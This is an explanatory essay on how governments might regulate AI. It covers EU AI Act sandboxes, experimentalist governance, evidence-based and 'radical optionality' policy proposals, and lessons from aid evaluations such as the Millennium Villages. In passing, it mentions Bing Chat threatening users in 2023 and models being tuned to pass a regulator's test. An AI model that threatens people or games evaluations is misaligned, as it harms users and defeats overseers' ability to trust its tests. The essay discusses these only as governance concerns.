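The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, which it may run alone or with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office open a sandbox, mainly for products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

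Suppose the company with the hiring tool wants to add a feature that scores recorded interviews. It does not know how to show that the feature treats applicants with different accents fairly, so it applies to its country's sandbox. Under a draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) by the European Commission's staff, a system would be eligible if it was not yet on the market or was about to undergo a substantial modification. Adding the feature could count as a substantial modification. The authority would then consider how much the company needs the sandbox, what regulators could learn, whether the project serves the public interest, and how innovative, mature and commercially viable it is.

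Article 58 of the AI Act requires the authority to decide on applications within three months. Small companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs, and may apply together with a customer, such as the supermarket that will use the tool. The draft would let unsuccessful applicants appeal and let authorities charge larger companies a fee in proportion to the cost.

The company and the authority next agree a sandbox plan. The draft would require the plan to state the aims of the test, its end date, the legal duties it covers, and where necessary how the company will manage risks and report serious incidents. If the company wants to test the feature on real applicants, it and the authority must agree specific safeguards, such as having a recruiter listen to every interview that the software scores poorly. The data protection authority also takes part, because the recordings are personal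 data.

During the test, the authority advises the company on what the law requires and looks for risks. If the software gives lower scores to people with a regional accent, the company must deal with the problem. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend or end the test, and must tell the AI Office if it does so.

Article 57 of the AI Act protects a company from fines for infringing the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection also covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the test and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to others, so an applicant who suffers a loss can still claim compensation where liability law allows it. This liability gives the company a reason to be careful even when no regulator will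 fine it.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, their results and what was learned. On request, it also certifies the activities the company completed successfully. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities and outside certifiers must take them into account in the company's favour and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. Under the draft, leaving the sandbox would not create a presumption that the tool complies with the Act, and the company would still have to complete the ordinary checks before selling it.

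Regulators elsewhere may learn less from the test than the company does. The Commission and the board of national regulators can read an exit report only if the company agrees, and the public can read it only if the authority agrees too. A company has most reason to refuse when a test has gone badly, but other regulators could often learn most from those tests. Article 57 partly makes up for this by requiring the authorities to publish annual reports, or summaries of them, which cover incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act.

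### Sandboxes before a law

The AI Act's sandboxes help companies comply with existing rules. The hiring company adjusts its product until it meets duties that legislators chose years earlier, and any lesson for legislators is a by-product. France's data protection authority worked in a similar way with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. European data protection law already required the service to collect no more personal data than it needed, but it was unclear how a chatbot could comply. After the trial, the authority recommended showing users standard prompts to enter as little personal data as possible, and filtering for terms that reveal sensitive information.

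Brazil launched its sandbox before passing an AI law, so the findings could still influence the final law. The country's data protection authority oversees the projects with help from academics and civil-society groups. A 2024 Utah statute created an AI office that can grant companies up to two years of "regulatory mitigation". This may mean an exemption from particular state laws, a cap on fines, or time to correct a violation before any penalty. The office spent its first half-year on mental health, and the legislature then passed a law on mental-health chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Utah's legislators could watch such products in use before deciding what to require of them.

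Under Utah's approach, companies outside the sandbox face no new duty until the legislature acts, and the companies that apply are probably more willing than most to work with a regulator. A Utah waiver also doesn't protect a company from California or federal law. The policy sandboxes that Cohen and colleagues propose would avoid relying on volunteers, because the agency could impose the trial rule on companies that would never have applied.

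### Trials as a substitute for rules

A government under pressure from industry can announce a trial instead of a law, and renew the trial when it ends. The government appears active, participating companies gain a reputation for responsibility, and everyone else carries on as before. Cohen and colleagues find that American sandboxes have generally leaned towards deregulation, relaxing oversight so that companies can experiment. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended sandboxes at federal agencies, although the country had no comprehensive federal AI law for their findings to inform.

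European sandboxes could also be used to loosen existing rules. The agreement of December 2026, which grew out of a Commission proposal made that September, allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, praises the proposal as a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification" and hopes it will help build a shared European culture of innovation. People who campaigned for the protections that a sandbox suspends might be less supportive.

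Defenders of trials reply that the danger comes from trials that have no underlying law and lead to no decision. A company that leaves an AI Act sandbox still has to comply with the Act, and Utah's waivers expire after two years at most. Utah's first project also ended in a law on one kind of chatbot rather than another trial, though this is thin evidence that other projects will do the same. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser would add that a government can pass a modest rule now and learn from enforcing it, so it does not have to choose between a trial and a rule. The objection matters less to Thierer, who thinks general law and targeted statutes are enough for most AI.

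This reply assumes that governments revise rules because they have learned something. When the Commission announced in 2025 that it would reopen the AI Act, European Digital Rights and other campaign groups suspected that it was yielding to pressure from the Trump administration. The duties that were then postponed had not yet applied, so the postponement could not have rested on evidence of how they worked. The records that Cohen and colleagues would require offer some protection against revisions made without evidence. If an agency has to write down in advance what it is testing and how it will judge the result, outsiders can check whether a later change followed from the evidence.

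## The case for prepared rules that are revised by design

Supporters of a third position want governments to plan how they will learn about AI, but to leave open much of what they will require of companies. They agree with planners that governments should act early, because hiring specialists, setting up reporting channels and passing laws takes years, but they share searchers' doubt that anyone yet knows enough to set detailed duties. They therefore favour iterative rules, which come with a date or procedure for changing them, and prepared rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. Both kinds of rule can cover all of AI or only the most capable models.

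### Problem-driven iterative adaptation

One version of this idea comes from development work. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, describe an African country that had received five large education projects in twenty years, each meant to build schools and make the education ministry more capable. The projects built the schools, but when donors came to design a sixth project, the ministry still had little ability to carry it out.

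Andrews and colleagues argue that donors pay governments to adopt laws and procedures that international experts recognise as good practice, so governments copy their outward form (isomorphic mimicry) whether or not services improve. In post-war Liberia and Afghanistan, for example, international organisations made laws on competitive bidding one of their first demands.

Their alternative, problem-driven iterative adaptation, has four principles, which they illustrate with a government that pays 30 percent more for school textbooks than its neighbours do and receives them a month late. First, reformers begin with that problem, which local people recognise, rather than with the missing bidding law. They trace its causes, and may find that the ministry is slow to specify what it needs or that nobody has kept proof of the supplier's failures. Second, senior officials allow their staff to depart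 from standard practice and try something small, such as sending monitors to a few districts for a month to record when the books arrive. Third, the monitors report what they learn every day and adjust their methods, so nobody has to wait for a final evaluation. Fourth, the reformers involve everyone whose cooperation they need, from the head teachers who receive the books to the politicians who protect the supplier.

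The government might end up keeping its supplier, because the country has no other, but signing contracts earlier and asking communities to inspect the supplier's work. Andrews and colleagues expect outsiders who took no part in finding such odd-looking solutions to be hard to convince.

In this kind of experiment, the team changes the measure as soon as it learns something, whereas researchers running a randomised trial hold the measure constant until the trial ends. The team reaches a workable answer sooner, but it may not be able to tell afterwards which change produced the improvement. Popper made the same objection to large reforms.

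Andrews and colleagues do not recommend their method for everything. Conventional projects have worked very well for building roads and expanding vaccination, where the technology is known and staff need little discretion. They fail more often when staff must make many judgements, deal with people face to face and resist temptations to do something else, and when nobody knows in advance what will work. Supervising AI companies has several of these features, since inspectors must judge whether a test was adequate and testing methods are unsettled. Keeping a register of models is closer to building a road, because the method is known and staff need little discretion.

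### Experimentalist governance

Problem-driven iterative adaptation is mainly a method for a single government. In *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011), the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin describe a cycle through which many governments or agencies can learn from one another. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups, first agree provisionally on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals in their own way. In return for this freedom, they must report their results regularly and submit to a peer review that compares them with others who tried different means. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures in light of the reviews.

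Suppose European countries agreed that hiring software should not disadvantage disabled applicants, and chose a measure of disadvantage. One country might require outside audits while another made employers publish their rejection rates. Each would report its results, and a country with poor results would have to explain them to its peers. The review might show that audits work better, or that the measure leaves out people who never apply because they can't use the online form. Advocates of experimentation welcome a variety of sandboxes and state laws, but that variety comes with no similar duty to compare results.

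Sabel and Zeitlin think the cycle suits problems that people can only learn to solve by working on them, and where no single actor can impose a solution. They count the 2008 United Nations convention on disability rights as an example. It sets open-ended goals such as "reasonable accommodation", gives national organisations a part in monitoring, and has an annual conference review how it is working. But they admit that participants with very different views may never agree on initial goals, and that a powerful participant can veto proposals it dislikes. In 2011 they were also unsure how well several of the newer international schemes would work.

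Some evidence comes from outside regulation. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research, sets provisional goals with each project team, follows progress closely, and changes or ends projects that keep missing their goals. Ditta, in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, cites research finding that ARPA-E's projects produce patents at a higher rate than comparable ones elsewhere in the Department of Energy. However, a funder can stop paying for a failed project, while a regulator that drops a failed rule still has to deal with the companies it was supervising.

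### An experimentalist reading of the AI Act

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) places the AI Act in the EU's "historically anticipatory and top-down regulatory tradition". The political scientist Ben Crum partly disagrees. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), he finds that legislators settled only a few matters in concrete terms, chiefly the bans, the registration of systems and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Most of the rest is procedure, with the detail left to standards bodies and to codes of practice that companies, academics and civil-society groups help to write. Even fines normally follow a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem.

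Crum also sees the Act's national supervision of high-risk systems and its central supervision of general-purpose models as two competing strategies. Central supervision might dominate if controls on models work well, because they could remove many of the risks in the products built on those models. If controls on products work better, model developers might have to adapt to them. Crum thinks this keeps Europe's options open, though he acknowledges that legislators may not have intended it.

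However, an open-ended law is only the first half of Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle; someone must then compare results and change the rules. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the AI Office, say the Act's incident reports, market surveillance, monitoring after sale and sandboxes resemble experimentalist governance, but they find that no common framework connects these sources of information.

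This is difficult partly because the people who produce the evidence and the people who must act on it have different training. When an article of the Act requires a system to be robust, an engineer will look for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer will ask what the article obliges the company to do. Neither can easily judge the other's answer, and for many properties, including bias and accuracy, experts have not agreed on a pass mark.

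Buscemi and colleagues propose a five-stage cycle: map each legal requirement onto a test, assess the system, report, learn and adapt. Companies and authorities would record what they learned at each of the first three stages separately from the proof of compliance, so that any test that turned out to be useless would be documented. They concede that their scheme does not prescribe how to do the hardest part, translating a legal concept into something measurable.

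When the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the Act in 2026, they wrote that experience with the parts already in force could inform the rest. They cited delays in standards and in setting up national authorities, and compliance that was more burdensome than expected. This is real feedback, but it concerns the burden of the rules more than whether they protect anyone.

### Rules that produce evidence

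Any cycle of review depends on observing the results. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for studying AI governance, identifies this as a gap in Lindblom's method, which assumes that decision-makers learn the consequences of each step, but AI harms are hard to observe. If companies hold most of the information, a government that waits for evidence may wait indefinitely.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make this their central argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which responds to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers had also argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

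Casper and colleagues reply that industries have used the same demand to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science too uncertain to justify drastic action on the climate. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that people can abuse the argument, but they don't prove that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone in this camp as alike, though they criticise five of the seventeen researchers for not disclosing ties to industry.

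A stronger argument for prepared rules is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because the documents could be used against them in court. Researchers study what they can measure, so they catch a model's openly racist remarks more easily than its subtler associations. A good record can also mislead, as it did for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the flight that destroyed it.

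Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. A lack of knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing knowledge.

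Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for such rules. Developers would register frontier models, assess their risks, commission independent assessments, and report serious incidents and how their systems are being used. They would also document their security and any procedure for shutting a system down. The law would protect whistleblowers, and each government would have an institute able to test models itself. Casper and colleagues accept that the amount of money or computing power spent on a model is a crude guide to its danger. They think this hardly matters for a registration requirement, because a bad threshold would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

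The two camps are closer than the argument suggests. The seventeen researchers also wanted a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not specify what role regulators should play in them. The camps mainly disagree about whether governments should require companies to supply this information before there is proof of harm.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI extend the argument from information to staff and legal powers. They start from four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Governments will have to oversee these systems somehow, because the systems would have military uses. Building an agency that can oversee them takes years. Winter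 and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of money on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worthwhile, given what is at stake. If a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of helping, it pays for itself on average when the help is worth more than $20 billion. That is a small sum compared with the stakes of an industrial revolution, but the same calculation would justify many programmes and does not help a legislature choose among them. It also leaves out the chance that a programme makes matters worse, which Winter and Bullock address by excluding measures that would noticeably slow innovation.

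Winter and Bullock put information first. Companies would publish what is safe to publish and report sensitive details, such as test results and security measures, to a government office. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it. Employees could report serious dangers even where nobody had broken a law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Winter and Bullock write that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal but could have done great harm.

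Governments would also hire more specialists than they currently need, so they could act quickly in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve of private experts whom the US government could call on, and security standards that would help AI companies stop foreign governments from stealing their models.

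A legislature could pass prepared rules, which Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments. For example, a law could require a developer to delay a release if government testers found that the model gave a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. Agencies rather than legislators would define which models the rules cover, so they could update the definition without a new law. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required another bill. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

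Updating a number does not solve every problem of definition. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold, but not the legislators' decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has created a new one with its own duties.

Winter and Bullock would avoid bans on development, licences that require prior proof of safety, and detailed rules about risks that nobody yet understands. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. In the Lawfare interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the danger that Europe's precautionary approach produces rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

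Winter and Bullock are cautious about deregulation too. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. They opposed the ban because it would have closed off the states' options before Congress had chosen a policy of its own. They would not greatly expand the president's emergency powers either, since a government could use them against its opponents. They cite the US Department of War, which in their view appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

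### Options that lapse

People who want stricter rules object that a government may never use the options it has prepared. Winter and Bullock cite a Biden administration proposal that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. About five companies would have had to send an email every few months, and none of them opposed the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

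The obvious remedy is to put such duties in a statute, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the American testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money. But they note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, and that bills to create a federal testing regime have had no serious chance. They advise people who want more to support these measures anyway and keep campaigning, because in April 2026 they saw no realistic prospect of a treaty or moratorium soon. In a shorter essay for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) accepts that people confident in restrictive rules will think the strategy does not go far enough, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo.

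A reader of that essay replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Prepared rules solve part of this problem, because legislators agree on the condition that triggers a rule before any company has a product at stake. Someone must still be able to measure that condition, and an agency must be willing to announce that it has occurred. Another reader doubted that American agencies could build the necessary expertise. The Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, so a president who dislikes a finding can replace the people responsible for it.

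### From reporting to heavy regulation

Supporters of permissionless innovation have the opposite worry, that an agency with new powers and a large staff will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously but answer that the powers they propose are mostly for gathering information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. Bullock admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse these powers. But he argues that an unprepared government is a greater danger to companies, because officials who know little about the technology are likely to regulate it clumsily if the public suddenly demands action.

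Casper and colleagues reply with a more principled argument: if reporting duties lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, and a democracy should not need protection from information about the products its citizens use. This is convincing where legislators respond to the evidence, but duties can also grow for other reasons, such as established companies' interest in keeping out competitors.

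One of the fifteen goals Casper and colleagues propose also blurs the line between process and substance. It would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its peers. A company that took fewer precautions than its rivals could then lose a lawsuit, so it would have to match them even though no legislator had required those precautions. Casper and colleagues welcome this as a race to the top, but a critic could fairly call it indirect substantive regulation.

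Legislators could limit such growth by making each reporting duty expire unless they vote to renew it. In a legislature that passes few laws, however, an expiry date makes a useful duty more likely to lapse through neglect. If the law instead requires reviews but keeps the duty in force by default, a useless duty can survive one review after another.

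## What development programmes show about plans and search

AI laws are too new for anyone to know which of these three approaches works best, but development agencies have run ambitious plans and flexible projects for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The best-known test of a plan is the Millennium Villages, in which Jeffrey Sachs put his ideas into practice. Dan Honig, then at Johns Hopkins University, compared thousands of aid projects to see whether agencies do better when they leave more decisions to field staff.

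### The Millennium Villages

Columbia University's Earth Institute launched the project in 2005 under Sachs's leadership. It aimed to meet the Millennium Development Goals in clusters of villages in ten African countries, at first within five years and later, once it had more money, by 2015. Staff subsidised fertiliser and better seed, built clinics and schools, gave out mosquito nets, trained health workers and improved roads and water supplies, all in the same places at once.

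The project's leaders chose no comparison villages at the start. *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. Earlier trials had shown that many of the measures worked, so the leaders mainly wanted to show that they could deliver the whole package on a fixed budget. They also could not afford to offer the package to comparison villages later, and were wary of involving people they would not help.

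Without comparing the villages with other places, nobody could tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The economists Clemens and Demombynes compared some of the villages with other rural areas of the same countries, and their estimates differed greatly from those of a simple before-and-after comparison. In 2012 the project's researchers withdrew a comparison of child deaths in the villages with the national rural trend because the figures covered different periods.

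### Ten sites over ten years

Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, tried to fill this gap afterwards. In 2015 they picked at least five comparison villages for each of the ten main sites. They used old health surveys and maps of soil, climate and travel time to the nearest city to look for places that had resembled the project villages before 2005 or soon after. They then surveyed 300 households in each project area and 300 in its comparison villages, and measured 40 outcomes.

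Thirty of the 40 outcomes were clearly better in the project villages, and none was clearly worse. A skilled attendant was present at 91 percent of births, compared with 69 percent in the comparison villages. The share of farming households using mineral fertiliser was twice as high as in the comparison villages. For every thousand births, 62 children died before the age of five, compared with 85 in the comparison villages. But 60 percent of people in both groups still consumed less than $1.25 a day. The project had set targets for 31 of the outcomes. It met ten and missed sixteen, and the results for the other five were too uncertain to judge.

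The 30 out of 40 figure makes the project look more successful than it was. Four of the outcomes concern mosquito nets, four malaria and four anaemia, and these overlapping measures account for ten of the 30 favourable results. Others, such as fertiliser use, measure what the project handed out or subsidised rather than whether people's lives improved.

The comparison was also weakest at the three sites with the largest gains, in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania. Mitchell and colleagues had no suitable early household data for these sites, so they had to match villages on geography alone. They acknowledge that the large gains could be due to poor matching, real success or some of both.

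### One site in northern Ghana

The British government paid for a later site in northern Ghana, which ran from 2012 to 2016 and covered 35 villages with about 27,000 people. It also commissioned an independent evaluation, which Barnett, Masset and colleagues (2018) summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana*. Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya (2019) analysed the data further in *Aiming High and Falling Low*.

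The evaluators chose 68 comparison villages at the start, half of them near the project and half farther away, and surveyed more than 2,000 households every year. They compared the change in the project villages with the change in the comparison villages, a method called difference in differences. For example, if school attendance rose by 12 percentage points in the project villages and by 4 in the comparison villages, the project's estimated effect would be 8 percentage points.

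Only seven of 29 indicators clearly improved. The share of births with a skilled attendant rose by 27 percentage points, the share of young children sleeping under treated nets by 39, and access to decent toilets by 30. Primary school attendance rose by about 8 points, and the share of people with incomes below $1.25 a day fell by about 9. But poverty measured by household spending did not fall, and there was no clear drop in child deaths or in the share of underweight children.

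The count is low partly because Masset and colleagues guarded against lucky results. If a project does nothing and researchers test 29 independent indicators at the 10 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95 percent. The study team therefore required stronger evidence for each indicator. They also ran a check that treated the comparison villages in one district as if they had received a project, and found apparent improvements in the use of nets and toilets. These indicators can therefore change a good deal for other reasons, and they account for two of the three largest gains in the real project.

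The same evaluation offers some evidence on whether the measures were complementary, as Sachs expected. Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of each measure, Y the benefit of the whole package and yᵢ the benefit of measure i on its own. The measures are complementary if

Y(x₁, …, xₙ) > y₁(x₁) + … + yₙ(xₙ)

A direct test would give some villages the package and others single measures, but the project's managers opposed such a design. Masset and colleagues compared costs instead, reasoning that if the measures helped one another, the package should achieve its results more cheaply than separate programmes. They estimated that separate programmes would have cost $4 million to $5 million, while the project cost $10.2 million. An extra year of schooling cost $655 in the project, compared with $5 to $91 in other studies. These comparisons are rough, because the other programmes served different populations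 and some of their costings left out existing infrastructure.

Masset and colleagues suspect the package suited the area badly. Malaria and primary school attendance were already close to the national average, so the project may have spent too much on them. The government and charities were also distributing nets and repairing clinics in the region, so the project partly duplicated their work. This resembles Easterly's complaint that planners know too little about local conditions. But the project was less rigid than the planners he describes, since its staff studied local needs beforehand and dropped some activities that failed.

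### Why the evaluations disagree

Gelman and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results. They were not neutral, because one of them was Sachs and all four had worked on the ten-site evaluation. They disclose this and give the other side credit on several points.

They first argue that the project had too little time for its full effect to appear. It spent its first two or three years putting up buildings and recruiting staff, and a clinic that opens in the third year can do little to reduce child deaths by the fifth. The main estimates for northern Ghana also average the effect over all four follow-up years. If the benefits were still growing, that average understates what the project had achieved by the end.

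Results also varied widely among the ten main sites, so a project that works on average could still do poorly in one place. Gelman and colleagues object that the northern Ghana evaluators treated uncertain results as zero. For example, the estimate for malaria in young children was a fall of 5.5 percentage points, but the data fit anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 3, so the result is weak evidence of either success or failure.

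The northern Ghana evaluation has the better comparison group. It has 2012 data on how both sets of villages were doing, whereas the ten-site evaluators could not rule out that the project and comparison villages had differed before the project began. Gelman and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the disagreement but say nobody can identify which differences matter most without more data. They also concede that the project should have had a control group from the beginning. Eran Bendavid, a physician at Stanford, called its absence "a wasted opportunity" in Stanford Health Policy's *The fog of development*.

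A longer project might well have saved more children's lives in northern Ghana, but a lack of time does not explain why ten years of work elsewhere left consumption poverty unchanged. Families did own more in the ten main sites and earn more in northern Ghana, and Gelman and colleagues think they saved the extra income or bought durable goods. The researchers also cite a large fall in northern Ghana on an index of several kinds of deprivation. However, *Sensitivity matters* (2020) traces most of that fall to a few indicators and concludes that living standards changed little.

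Gelman and colleagues add that the Villages never tested the big push, because a village project cannot build a national power grid or road network. Masset and colleagues see the project as at least a small-scale test. If Gelman and colleagues are right, the project's results, whether disappointing or favourable, neither refute nor support Sachs's theory of poverty traps.

### A bundle that worked

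Bundled programmes can succeed, as the well-tested "graduation" programme shows. BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, developed it for very poor households. Each household receives an asset such as goats, training in looking after it, regular visits, help with saving, and temporary support with food or cash. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015) tested versions in six countries, randomly choosing which households took part. A year after the help ended, households that had received it were still better off on average than those that had not.

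Masset and colleagues report that the graduation programme in northern Ghana produced benefits worth 133 percent of its cost. They estimate that matching the Millennium Villages' income gains there would have cost the programme $2.8 million, and that the Villages spent between $1.8 million and $3.6 million to achieve them. The two programmes therefore offered similar value on income alone. The Villages compared badly mainly on schooling and health.

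The trials also answer part of Popper's objection to large reforms. A trial of a fixed bundle with a fair comparison group can show whether the bundle works as a whole, though not which parts are necessary. The graduation programme was easier to test this way than the Villages because researchers could assign it to some households and not their neighbours, whereas the Villages included shared infrastructure such as roads.

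### Freedom for staff in the field

Even a good plan needs people to carry it out, and their managers must decide how closely to control them. A project worker may notice that a minister is about to lose his job and want to start working with the civil servants who will remain. If head office judges her only on targets set two years earlier, she has little reason to look for such changes and may not be free to act on them. Honig (2018) argues in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* that agencies with insecure political support tend to control staff too tightly because they need numbers to show politicians.

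Honig compiled a database of more than 14,000 projects. His main published analysis uses 9,312 of them, completed by nine agencies between 1994 and 2013 and rated for success from 1 to 6. He could not directly observe how much freedom field staff had, so he scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1 using surveys of donors and recipient governments. These covered such things as how predictable the agency's aid was and how far it let recipient governments manage the money. A separate survey of 28 experts gave a similar ranking. He measured unpredictability with an index of how fragile each country's government and society were, from 0 for the most stable to 25.

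In simplified form, with U for a country's fragility and A for an agency's autonomy, his basic estimate is

rating = agency's baseline − 0.170U + 0.205(U × A)

Each extra point of fragility therefore changes the rating by −0.170 + 0.205A, where A is the agency's autonomy. The rating falls by about 0.055 points for the least autonomous agency in the sample (A = 0.56) and by about 0.006 for the most autonomous (A = 0.80). In 2014, Armenia scored 7 for fragility and Nigeria scored 17. Across that 10-point difference, the least autonomous agency's ratings would fall by more than half a point and the most autonomous agency's by about 0.06.

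The estimate compares each agency's projects only with one another, so it shows that autonomous agencies' performance held up better in difficult places, not that they did better overall. A later paper, *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig 2020), reports that this advantage came from work that is hard to verify from a distance. For example, agencies gained from discretion when they helped to run a transport system, but not when they built a road.

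Honig's interviews in South Africa suggest why. USAID, the American aid agency, and DFID, its British counterpart at the time, both tried to improve how local governments managed their money. USAID's contractors held training sessions and counted the people who attended. Several people who worked on the project thought the training achieved little, but they had to report the attendance numbers. DFID placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals. DFID's project also had mixed results, but Honig judges it substantially more successful.

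Targets worked better in another of Honig's cases. *A new perspective on aid delivery* (Curtain, 2018), a review of his book, describes how USAID's approach of measuring results against targets helped to stop mothers passing HIV to their children. DFID's open-ended project in the same setting failed because it did not concentrate on delivering the treatment. When an agency knows what works and can count it, freedom to do something else may be a disadvantage.

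The main weakness of the statistical evidence is that agencies often rated their own projects. Consistent generosity would not distort the result, because Honig compares each agency only with itself. The result would be misleading if autonomous agencies became more lenient in fragile countries, where outsiders find it hardest to check their ratings. Honig found the same pattern after allowing for who did the rating. He also read the files of about a dozen World Bank projects without knowing their scores, and his own rating never differed from the official one by more than a point. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but a half-point bias would be enough to produce his main finding.

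The sample also has only nine agencies. DFID scored 0.80 for autonomy and the other eight scored between 0.56 and 0.68, so much of the contrast depends on DFID. The pattern among the other eight is uneven. The European Commission had the lowest autonomy of the nine, yet its ratings fell less steeply with fragility than those of the Asian Development Bank, which had considerably more autonomy. The sample includes none of the ten least autonomous agencies in the donor survey.

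### From aid to AI

AI regulators work under some of the conditions in which Honig found discretion useful. Officials in a capital do not know how night-shift nurses use diagnostic software. They can also check whether a company has filed a risk assessment much more easily than whether it manages its risks well. A regulator that must defend its budget every year could end up counting filings, as USAID counted trainees. The HIV case suggests that fixed targets and central control may suit simpler duties, such as reporting an incident on time.

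To find out whether the AI Act makes hiring tools fairer, a government needs to know how those tools treated applicants before the Act's duties applied. The postponement of many of these duties gives it more time to collect that information. A comparison group would be harder to find. In the case of the Villages, Masset and colleagues saw no sign that the project's benefits had spread to nearby villages, so those villages remained a fair comparison. But a software company that fixes its product for Europe may sell the same version everywhere, and a comparison with other countries would then understate what the law achieved.

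Companies also respond to regulation more strategically than villagers respond to a clinic. They can tune a model to pass the regulator's test, withhold bad results or lobby for a weaker rule. In this respect, China's policy experiments and the reform of the former Communist economies are closer parallels than village projects, because those governments were changing the rules for businesses. Strategic behaviour is a reason to give inspectors discretion, since companies soon learn to satisfy a fixed measure. It also makes discretion riskier, because companies have more to gain from influencing an inspector who has more of it.

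Honig accepts that field staff can be captured or wrong. *Choices, choices*, an International Growth Centre commentary on his book, argues that discretion works only if staff share the organisation's goals, and puts most weight on hiring the right people. It recounts his example of a project in East Timor that trained agricultural advisers, who then kept leaving for better jobs. AI regulators could easily have the same problem, because the companies they supervise want people with the same skills and can usually pay more. Inspectors must also treat competitors alike, which limits how far they can improvise.

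The Villages' planners had another advantage that AI regulators lack. Mosquito nets and fertiliser had been tested in trials before the project began, and both work in much the same way ten years later. Few AI rules have comparable evidence, and an evaluation after ten years might mostly describe systems no longer in use. These problems count against fixing a detailed package in advance, but also against waiting for a long trial to finish. Honig found that discretion helped most in unpredictable places, which may favour it here too. He studied fragile countries rather than changing technologies, so applying his finding to AI is a guess, though a reasonable one.

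When an aid project fails, most of the loss falls on its donors and the people it was meant to help. A government that experiments with loose rules for frontier models may endanger people in other countries, who have no say in it. Honig's ratings are a poor guide to that risk, because a small improvement in the average project is weak evidence about how often rare disasters will happen. His evidence is more useful for deciding how to supervise hiring tools or medical software, where regulators see many cases and can learn from ordinary failures, than for deciding whether to allow the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

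## Whether a comprehensive framework can be put into effect on time

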